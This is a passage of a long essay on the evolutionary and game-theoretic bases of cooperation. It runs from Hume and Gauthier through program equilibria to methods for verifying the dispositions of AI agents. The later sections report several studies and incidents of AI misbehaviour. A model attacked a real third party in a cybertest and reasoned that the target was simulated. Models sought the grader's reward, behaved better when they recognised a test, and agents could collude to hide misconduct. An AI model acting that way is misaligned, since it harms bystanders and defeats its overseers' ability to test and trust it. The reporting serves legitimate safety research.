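|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The machine matched the hand coding about 80 per cent of the time. People had found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs compared, while the machine flagged 579, of which only 110 were correct. A program that never flagged family values would have done better, matching the hand coding 94 per cent of the time. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. The results for bravery differ partly because the machine's list also covered generosity.

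Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that the overestimate is probably similar in all societies, so the values should be about as common in the 196 new societies as in the original 60. But word counts can't distinguish praise from criticism, so the larger study shows that these topics come up almost everywhere, but not whether people approve of the behaviour. The evidence for universal approval still comes mainly from the original 60 societies.

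### Does the theory explain too much?

Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counter-examples. One anthropologist wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that the Navajo recognise no moral obligation to return a favour, although a third described repayment as central to Navajo life. Several societies admired daring thefts, especially from enemies.

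Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between values, in which admiration for a thief's courage outweighs respect for property. Curry's theory allows for such conflicts. He argues that people will condemn one form of cooperation when it obstructs a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. But a critic can almost always find some larger form of cooperation after the fact. To avoid this problem, the theory would have to predict in advance which value will win.

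In comments published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what could refute the theory. Utilitarians may deny that family ties have special moral weight, and anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for societies with such views and found none, so utilitarians and anarchists are probably outliers. They also cited a questionnaire study in which the seven values varied separately, as the theory predicts.

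The prediction that morals vary with the kind of cooperation people need is more demanding, and neither study of the archive tested it. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* offers some relevant evidence from the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups with more trade and money told more stories about trust and about moral values that apply to everyone. This fits the idea that people who deal with strangers need different norms from those who deal mainly with relatives, although Enke says the evidence that markets caused the difference is tentative.

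Bloom's other objection concerns purity. Many societies condemn masturbation, bestiality or the mistreatment of corpses, and people outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are not objecting to a failure to cooperate. Curry and colleagues replied that people moralise disgust only where it helps to solve a cooperative problem. Corpses can spread disease, and rules against infidelity protect agreements between partners. They suggested that bestiality may signal an inability to attract a mate, which seems strained. The 2019 study shows that people moralise cooperation, but it can't show whether they also moralise other things, because it coded only the seven cooperative behaviours.

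Harmful customs raise a similar problem. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study, cited the taboo on killing cows in India, which they said had caused overgrazing and hunger. Curry and colleagues suggested that people might regard cows as family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth. Any of these might be true, but having four explanations before investigating illustrates the worry that the theory can be fitted to customs afterwards. They also gave a better, more general reply, that strategies which usually help people cooperate can misfire, especially in new circumstances. Boyd and Richerson's result suggests that some customs may never have helped anyone cooperate, and may persist because people punish those who break them.

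### Explaining a norm and justifying it

Even a complete explanation of a norm would not show that people ought to follow it. Skyrms writes that evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do", and that existing social contracts are not altogether admirable. For example, Curry and colleagues found respect for property in nine out of ten societies, but what people could own varied, and in some places it included other people. Respecting one another's claims to slaves may prevent fights among slaveholders, but it does not justify slavery.

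Curry and colleagues judge behaviour by whether it promotes cooperation, but this standard leaves open whose cooperation counts. Slaveholders, for example, cooperate with each other while coercing the people they enslave. Someone who wants to condemn this arrangement could add the premise that everyone's interests matter, or that a norm must be acceptable to all who live under it, but a norm's survival supports neither premise.

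The same gap affects the instrumental case. A person who wants others to trust him has reason to follow the norms they enforce, whatever those norms are. This is a reason to be honest in a society that values honesty, but in the group that burns its grain, it is a reason to burn grain and fine anyone who refuses. Where neighbours shun people who shelter runaway slaves, it is a reason to turn the runaways away. Reformers can sometimes change these incentives by forming a cluster, as stag hunters do, so that they can deal with each other while they are still few.

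## When the strong have no need of the weak

Reformers can form a cluster because each has something to offer the others. The mechanisms discussed so far, including reciprocity, reputation and visible benevolence, all benefit an agent only if others can give it something it wants or withhold it. Some beings can do neither, and they can't fight back.

### Hume's creatures

Hume's *Enquiry* of 1751 imagines rational creatures who live among people but have "such inferior strength, both of body and mind" that they can never resist or make anyone suffer for provoking them. Hume thought that humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could own nothing. Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the creatures can still obey, give up possessions and resent their position, and that they lack only the power to make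 their resentment matter.

Hume saw that people could mistake other people for such creatures. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas this way, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". This mistake is a serious practical problem because the strong usually decide for themselves who is too weak to be owed justice.

Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, defends Hume against the charge that he left the weak without moral protection. Hume held that a father must care for his children and that the rich must help the destitute. Sugden argues that Hume took these duties as seriously as the duty to repay a debt, though he thought they came from different feelings. This defence does little to support the instrumental case, because duties of humanity come from sympathy, and someone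 without sympathy gains nothing by treating the weak gently.

### Who falls outside the contract

Gauthier accepted a similar conclusion. He wrote in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". His constrained maximiser cooperates only where she expects to gain, and she expects no gain from cooperating with these groups. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes Peter Vallentyne's summary of Gauthier's view, which adds children and future generations to the list. Vallentyne explains that they offer able adults nothing that those adults can't get unilaterally. A farmer, for example, can take a cow's milk without her agreement.

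The contract is hypothetical, as the philosopher Eggers notes, so the cow's inability to sign it is not the reason for leaving her out. Contract theories with less selfish foundations may exclude her too. *Contractualism on animals*, a set of lecture notes by Peter Carruthers, argues that a contract among rational agents, like the one John Rawls proposed, seems to give moral standing only to rational agents.

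Gauthier told readers who found his conclusion repugnant to ask what weight their intuitions could have if morality is to be part of rational choice. His reply is consistent, but it means his theory justifies only part of what most people call morality.

Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints about theories that base justice on mutual advantage: they can't protect vulnerable people, they don't guarantee protection, and they probably won't provide it. A single example of such a theory protecting vulnerable people can answer the first complaint. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf argued that critics wrongly assume only contributors may benefit.

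Sugden modelled his mutual aid game on working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workers took up collections for sick colleagues. Suppose a group has ten members, two of whom can never contribute. One member, chosen at random, falls sick in each period. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and brings the sick person 5. Over ten periods, an able member is sick once on average and receives 5 from each of the seven other able members, or 35 in total. He pays 1 in each of the other nine periods, so he gains 26 overall.

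A rule that includes the two vulnerable members can last. If an able member refuses to help one of them, he saves 1 but loses his good standing. He then has a one-in-ten chance of being the next to fall sick and missing out on 35, an expected loss of 3.5 if the group is sure to continue.

In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) asks why self-interested people would choose this rule. If the able members excluded the other two, each would give up 7 instead of 9 and gain 28 instead of 26. Protecting the vulnerable is possible, but every able member would do better with a narrower rule.

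Eriksson also considers whether severely disabled people contribute in ways that others overlook. Some do, as Stephen Hawking did in physics, and ramps or training would let more people contribute. But self-interested people would pay for these only if they brought in more than they cost. Other philosophers suggest that vulnerable people give their carers trust or love in return. Eriksson replies that people without disabilities can be trusting too, and that nobody's survival should depend on making a carer feel loved.

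### When peace pays

A simple model illustrates how power affects the strong party's choice. Suppose it gains g in each period by cooperating with a weaker party and would gain a in each period alone. It can seize the weaker party's resources once, for a gain of S, but the conflict would cost it K and end cooperation for good. It values a gain one period from now at d times the same gain today. Peace then pays when

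g/(1 − d) > S − K + a/(1 − d).

The table uses g = 10, d = 0.9 and S = 50. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Gain per period alone (a) | Cost of conflict (K) | Value of peace | Value of seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| 6 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 9 | 20 | 100 | 120 |

Peace can fail because the strong party no longer needs the weak one, as when a rises from 4 to 9, or because the weak one can no longer resist effectively, as when K falls from 20 to 5. The condition for peace can also be written as (g − a)/(1 − d) > S − K, where the left side is what the strong party would lose by managing alone. If a equals g, that loss is zero, and the strong party gains by attacking whenever the spoils exceed the cost, however patient it is. An AI system that outgrew its dependence on people would be moving towards this case.

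Even when the strong party gains more from peace than from attacking, the terms of that peace may be unfair. In the last row, the weaker party could prevent an attack by handing over slightly more than 2 in every period, if it had that much to give. The model also leaves out forced labour, which might benefit the strong party more than either peace or a single seizure.

The damage from conflict deters an attack only if the strong party expects to suffer it. Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira tested this with 328 students in Osaka (*Deterring Exploitation*, 2024). Both players in a pair started with 1,000 yen, and one could take any share of the other's money. In the basic game, the victim could respond only by destroying some of their own money, including the part about to be taken. Takers took 54 per cent on average.

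In another version, victims could instead destroy the taker's original money at no cost to themselves. They retaliated much more often, but takers still took 59 per cent. The rate fell to 36 per cent only when retaliation was free and the powerful player could also give money. Drouvelis and colleagues think taking seems worse when giving is an option, so takers expected harsher revenge. The ability to hurt a stronger party may therefore offer little protection if that party doesn't foresee anger.

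### Uncertainty about future strength

A strong party has more reason to accept limits if it might lose a fight or become weak later. In *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander shows how little a weak majority can achieve without such uncertainty. He imagines a hundred men, numbered by strength, who meet at random. The stronger man always wins and can rob the weaker. Someone proposes that everyone sign a ban on robbery.

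Mr. 25 would be the robber in about a quarter of his encounters and the victim in the rest, so he would gain from a universal ban. So would everyone else in the weaker half, but Mr. 51 to Mr. 100 won't sign. Mr. 50 then has no reason to sign either, because he would give up robbing weaker men without gaining protection from anyone stronger. Mr. 49 is now in the same position, and so on until nobody signs.

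Alexander suggests, without working it out, that random fights could change this. Suppose a man's chance of winning is his share of the two fighters' combined strength, and strengths run from 1 to 100. Mr. 100 would lose about 31 per cent of his fights. He would gain from a ban on any attack that hurts the victim more than 2.3 times as much as it helps the attacker, and so would all the weaker men. But if he were ten times as strong, he would lose only 5 per cent of his fights, and would gain from a ban only on attacks that did more than about twenty times as much harm as good.

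Illness and age also make strong people weak. Eriksson describes a later model by Vanderschraaf in which people are sometimes productive and sometimes helpless. Even someone who shares only with helpless people does better under a rule of equal sharing if they are helpless more than 29 per cent of the time. The same threshold results if the value of a good is the square root of its size. Someone who gives away half of one unit then loses 0.29 in value, and someone who receives half a unit gains 0.71, so gains and losses balance for a person who is helpless 29 per cent of the time.

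Eriksson argues that this protection stops where people can tell who will always be helpless. Healthy adults may fear a future accident, but they know that they were not born severely disabled. They also know that they will never be farm animals or people born three centuries from now.

### Coalitions of the weak

Weak parties can make conflict more damaging to the strong by acting together. In many small societies, people ridicule, shun or physically punish anyone who gives orders or refuses to share, which Christopher Boehm calls reverse dominance. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, tested the effect of such threats on 256 students in groups of four. In each round, one student divided 100 points among the group. The other three could then each spend up to 10 of their own points trying to wipe out the divider's share. An equal split would have given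 the three 75 points in total.

| How easily the three could act together | Average points offered to the three |
|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 |
| Hard | 52 |
| Medium | 63 |
| Easy | 66 |

Dividers responded to the threat as soon as they learned of it, before anyone had carried it out. But when a coalition needed everyone's full support, offers were barely higher, and dividers lost their points in only 2 per cent of those rounds. Each member could gain by leaving the others to contribute, as with the punishment of free riders. Even dividers who faced no threat gave each of the others about 17 points when they could have given 10, so power did not make them entirely selfish.

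Weak parties may not need to organise if they can avoid bullies. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulated contests over resources, with a convention for when hosts and visitors should yield. When 20 agents met at random and differences in power were large, the convention collapsed, and the stronger half always fought while the weaker half always gave way. Power differences also damaged cooperation among language-model agents in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), cutting the survival rate of a shared resource by 65 per cent on average.

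When Foley and colleagues let agents choose whom to visit, at most about a fifth became bullies, and the convention survived among the rest. In another version, power depended on past gains, so bullies lost power once others avoided them. But agents in these simulations could gain only by dealing with one another. Avoiding a strong party punishes it much less if it can do nearly as well alone.

Strong parties can also form coalitions, as Alexander notes and as slaveholders did. Even an alliance of the fairly weak has little reason to admit those who add no strength to it. Animals and infants can't organise at all, and future generations can't threaten anyone alive now.

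### What bystanders can do

People who can defend themselves may still care how someone treats those who can't. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which players could give money to one another and to the children's charity UNICEF. UNICEF could not repay them, but other players rewarded those who had donated. Donors received these rewards only when donations were public, and players gave far less in private.

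Bystanders can make peace worthwhile for the strong party when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose they reward decent treatment of the weak with dealings worth B in each period. In the earlier example with a = 9 and K = 20, the strong party does better with peace if B is more than 2. If only 40 per cent of bystanders find out how the strong party behaves, the dealings that all bystanders could offer must be worth more than 5 in total. But a party that needs nobody can ignore bystanders too, and bystanders who approve of slavery may reward cruelty.

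Bystanders may also distrust people whose concern for strangers competes with loyalty to friends and family. In *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked participants to consider a firefighter who could save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work might save many lives. Participants put 56 of their 100 tokens into a joint project when their partner favoured saving the mother, and 51 when the partner favoured saving the negotiator. In a second experiment, participants entrusted 6.1 of 10 tokens to a partial partner and 4.4 to an impartial one. But *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018) reports that people did not cooperate more with partial partners in similar games, so the size of the penalty for impartiality is uncertain.

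### Benevolence towards those who can't repay

A selfish bystander still has one good reason to watch how people treat the weak: he may become weak himself. Suppose Ben is looking for a business partner and has a one-in-ten chance of an illness that would leave him permanently unable to work. If he fell ill, his partner's help would be worth 30 to him and leave her 6 worse off. A reliable promise of that help, made in advance, is therefore worth 3 to Ben and leaves his partner 0.6 worse off on average. Both gain if he gives her 1 in return by accepting less favourable terms.

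Ben can't rely on this promise from a calculating partner, who would save 6 by abandoning him once he was ill. Ann cares about Ben, so she would help him because he needed it. She gains 0.4 on average from her benevolence, but only because she wouldn't ask whether helping him still benefited her once he fell ill.

The same reasoning applies if Ann later grows so powerful that she no longer needs anyone. If she had kept checking whether kindness served her other goals, she would now find that it didn't, and would stop. But if she cares about Ben for his own sake, she will consider how it would affect him if she stopped caring, which gives her a reason to stay benevolent even when he is no longer useful to her.

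This explains why she would look after a former partner, but not why she would care about animals or distant strangers. Sugden offers a possible explanation, taken from Hume's remark that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". People who believe that everyone who isn't sick should contribute can easily come to believe that everyone should contribute if they can. Sympathy might spread in a similar way, from useful partners to anyone who suffers.

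Concern for others might also stay narrow, like that of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Bayesian Reciprocators. Suppose broad benevolence brings Ann 3 in each period from people who trust her, and she gives up 1 to help those who can never repay her. She gains 2, but would gain 3 if she could limit her sympathy to people who can repay her without losing any trust. Broad benevolence therefore has the advantage only if people can't easily limit their sympathy like this, or if others trust them less when they do.

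*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) found that uncalculating helpers were more trustworthy, as Jordan and colleagues had. But it found only mixed evidence that observers trusted these helpers more, and without that extra trust the helpers gain nothing from being uncalculating.

Ann gained from her benevolence because she had it while she still needed partners. An agent that already needs nobody and has never cared about anyone would gain nothing by starting to care.

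## Verifying the dispositions of artificial agents

A person's benevolence attracts partners only if others can recognise it, and people learn little about each other's intentions from half an hour of conversation. Software might be easier to judge. An engineer can read a program's code, copy it and run the copy in any situation she likes. A program that makes no random choices will do the same thing every time it gets the same input.

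### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988.

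Suppose Ann and Ben play the donation game once, with b = 5 and c = 1, and both submit CliqueBot. The programs match, so both cooperate and each earns 4. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she earns at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between two selfish people who will never meet again. Binmore would say they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma, since Ann's choice of program now affects what Ben's program does. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because Ann can't earn more than 0 against a program that always defects.

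A mimic can't fake this signal, because any program with the same text behaves the same way. But the test is far too strict. If Ben's programmer renames a variable or adds a blank line, the two programs no longer match, and both players get nothing. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never cooperate.

### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to its partner's behaviour, however the partner's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, describes one called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

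Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This condition seems circular in the same way as that of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves the circularity. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find that the other cooperates and would cooperate itself, so S would be true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system using the programs' code, so the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true". Löb's theorem then implies that S is provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

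The theorem seems surprising, but its proof is short. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can prove that L is provable, and from this and L it can prove S. By assumption, S is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L states. The system has now proved L, and S follows.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Andrew Critch and colleagues studied a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. They showed that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies the proof system in full and verifies its results with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

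A program can use proofs to decide when to cooperate without being benevolent. Bárász and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against a program that always cooperates. It does better than FairBot wherever unconditional cooperators exist, just as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator did better than Gauthier's constrained maximiser.

### Cooperation by simulation

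In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its partner's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Suppose ε is 0.1, so Ann's and Ben's programs each cooperate unconditionally a tenth of the time and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. Each simulation can start another, but the chain averages nine simulations, and only about one chain in 200 reaches fifty. The last program in the chain cooperates unconditionally, and each program before it copies that choice, so Ann and Ben always cooperate.

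Now suppose Ben submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p when it reads Ann's. Ann's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, so Ben earns on average

5(0.1 + 0.9p) − p = 0.5 + 3.5p.

He does best when p is 1, which earns him 4. If his program always defects, he earns 0.5 and Ann loses 0.1. In general, cooperating is his best reply if ε is less than 1 − c/b, which is 0.8 here. Generous tit for tat had the same limit on how often it could forgive a defection.

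This calculation assumes that Ben's program can't detect whether it is running in a simulation or in the real game. That holds in the mathematical model, where the program reads the same input either way. If it could detect the difference, Ben would have it cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, and he would earn 5 instead of 4.

The table shows how the three kinds of program treat different partners.

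| Partner | CliqueBot | FairBot | Simulation, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| A reworded copy | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always defects | defects | defects | cooperates 10% of the time |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that relies on proof can cooperate with one that relies on simulation, so Ann and Ben don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

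In larger groups, simulations can multiply without end. With three players, a program that doesn't cooperate outright has to simulate two others. If the probability ε of cooperating outright is 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process finishes only about one time in nine. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that they can stop simulating at the same time.

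All these programs see everything about each other, which is rare in practice. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that know only which programs their partner might be and the probability of each. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and the replicator dynamics also led to more of it. They regard this as a risk. If two AI agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct, they cooperate by both keeping quiet. Agents that can verify each other may therefore be harder for people to control.

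### Why trained networks are harder to check

A language model is also a program, but its code specifies little of what it does. The code mostly gives instructions for multiplying and adding a huge list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs score well, without anyone writing a rule such as "cooperate if the partner will". Nobody knows how to prove that the model will cooperate, because a proof would have to start from billions of weights and cover every conversation the model might have.

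A computer can still quickly check that two files of weights are identical. But two copies of a model may behave differently if they have different instructions, documents or tools. Ann would also need to know that Ben is actually running the file he showed her.

Simulation carries over best to artificial agents. Testers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, and it won't remember earlier attempts unless they let it. But a model that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built 297 scenarios in which models worked as research agents inside AI companies. If a model behaved well in one run of each, its failure rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks. AISI advises caution about its results, partly because the scenarios cover only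 some kinds of misconduct.

### What models say and what they do

Asking a model what it considers wrong may not help much in verifying its dispositions, although it would be much easier. An incident in July 2026 shows why. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had given it internet access and turned off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

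Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used a simulation to recreate the moment just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue its task in some runs, and in others asked it directly about the target and what the test allowed.

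After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet after all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between the models' answers and their actions in just three models.

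In runs where they attacked, the models mentioned possible harm to real people in their written reasoning only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded that the target was simulated, and gave bad reasons for this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the target wasn't real. Honest confusion should sometimes produce mistakes in the other direction, so this pattern supports their suggestion of motivated reasoning.

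Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model's stated values are sincere in a sense but still a poor guide to its conduct. Hume's knave, by contrast, knows that he is cheating, though a partner who relied on either would lose just as much.

### Conduct that depends on the grader

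Much of a modern model's training uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This could produce a model that does what its developers intended, or one that does whatever it believes the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

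*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its graders or OpenAI's leaders when their preferences conflict. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learned that graders reward one style of computer code while OpenAI's leaders prefer another, and the second learned the reverse. The researchers measured how much more often the first copy used the first style than the second copy did. The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the leaders, and 0 for one that ignored both.

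They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training progressed. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the gap stayed small throughout, so the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early version much less.

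Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one feature of coding style, this model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method therefore seems to measure something real. But the o3 versions were unfinished, and the result doesn't show how a released model behaves after safety training. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may not solve the problem, because it could change what a model believes graders reward without changing its underlying preferences.

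Glaucon wanted to take away a just man's rewards and see whether he stayed just. Nobody can run that experiment on a person, but the researchers came close with a model. They changed what the model believed about its rewards while keeping the rest of it nearly the same, and found that much of the late version's honesty depended on the reward.

### Models that recognise tests

Oesterheld's program could rely on a simulation because its partner couldn't tell that it was in one, but language models are increasingly able to tell. OpenAI has said its newer models often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their recreation of the incident because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. The reasoning of Claude Opus 5.5,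 the model that behaved best, also showed more signs that it suspected a test, which may partly explain why it didn't attack.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly. The researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated 34 per cent of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

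A clean record is weak evidence of a good disposition if the model can recognise nearly every test. Suppose a bad model misbehaves in a third of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it never recognises a test, it has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of passing twenty. If it recognises half of them, the chance is still under 3 per cent, but if it recognises 95 per cent, the chance rises to 71 per cent. A good model always passes, so good models would then pass only 1.4 times as often as bad ones. This is about the same ratio as in the illustration based on short conversations between students, where it was too low for Gauthier's argument to work with his own payoffs.

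Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but models are getting better at noticing small inconsistencies in them. The alternative is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model.

### Inside the model and its history

One source of evidence about a model's dispositions is its written reasoning, which monitors already read. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without putting them into words. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor. For example, a false claim that the target is simulated makes an attack look harmless. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

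Interpretability research tries to read a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor of this kind that detected awareness of the grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Such a monitor can detect a thought that the model never wrote down, but it can't yet establish what the model will do with that thought, which is what a partner needs to know.

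Training records offer a third kind of evidence. A developer can record what a model was rewarded for and save versions along the way, whereas nobody has a full account of what a person was rewarded for as a child. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking these versions for reward-seeking, because a finished model may have learned to hide it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case about OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. It argues that tests of a final model could not have caught this, since the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

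### Outside assessors

Developers hold most of this evidence, and they have an interest in a favourable verdict. They also have reasons not to publish all of it, because some would help competitors or criminals. In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outsiders examine it on the public's behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

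METR soon showed some independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The arrangement still limited what METR could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had made cuts, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

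OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' control, and whether reasoning about this would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

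OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but it means the public may learn of a problem only after OpenAI has dealt with it.

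Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Assessors' verdicts also go out of date quickly, because a developer can retrain a model within weeks, and the new version may keep the same name but have a different disposition. A person's character usually changes slowly, so a good reference from last year still has some value.

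## Experiments on reputation and cooperation among AI agents

Researchers have also had language models play one another in many of the games that biologists and economists devised for people, and the models often cooperate. But cooperation alone doesn't show that a model is responding to the rewards of cooperating, because its training text describes these games and developers train models to be helpful.

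A better test is to vary the rewards for cooperating. An agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons should do so when others will hear about it and respond, and should stop when they won't. An agent that cooperates equally in both cases is following a habit, which its partners may welcome but which isn't evidence that cooperating serves the agent's other goals.

### Cooperation across generations

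Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied groups of 12 agents playing a donation game for 12 rounds. The recipient received two units for every unit the donor gave up, and no two agents met twice. Donors saw how much the recipient had last given and to whom, how much that partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The agents were told to finish with as much as possible, but they didn't know which round would be the last. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, where six new agents joined them and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations.

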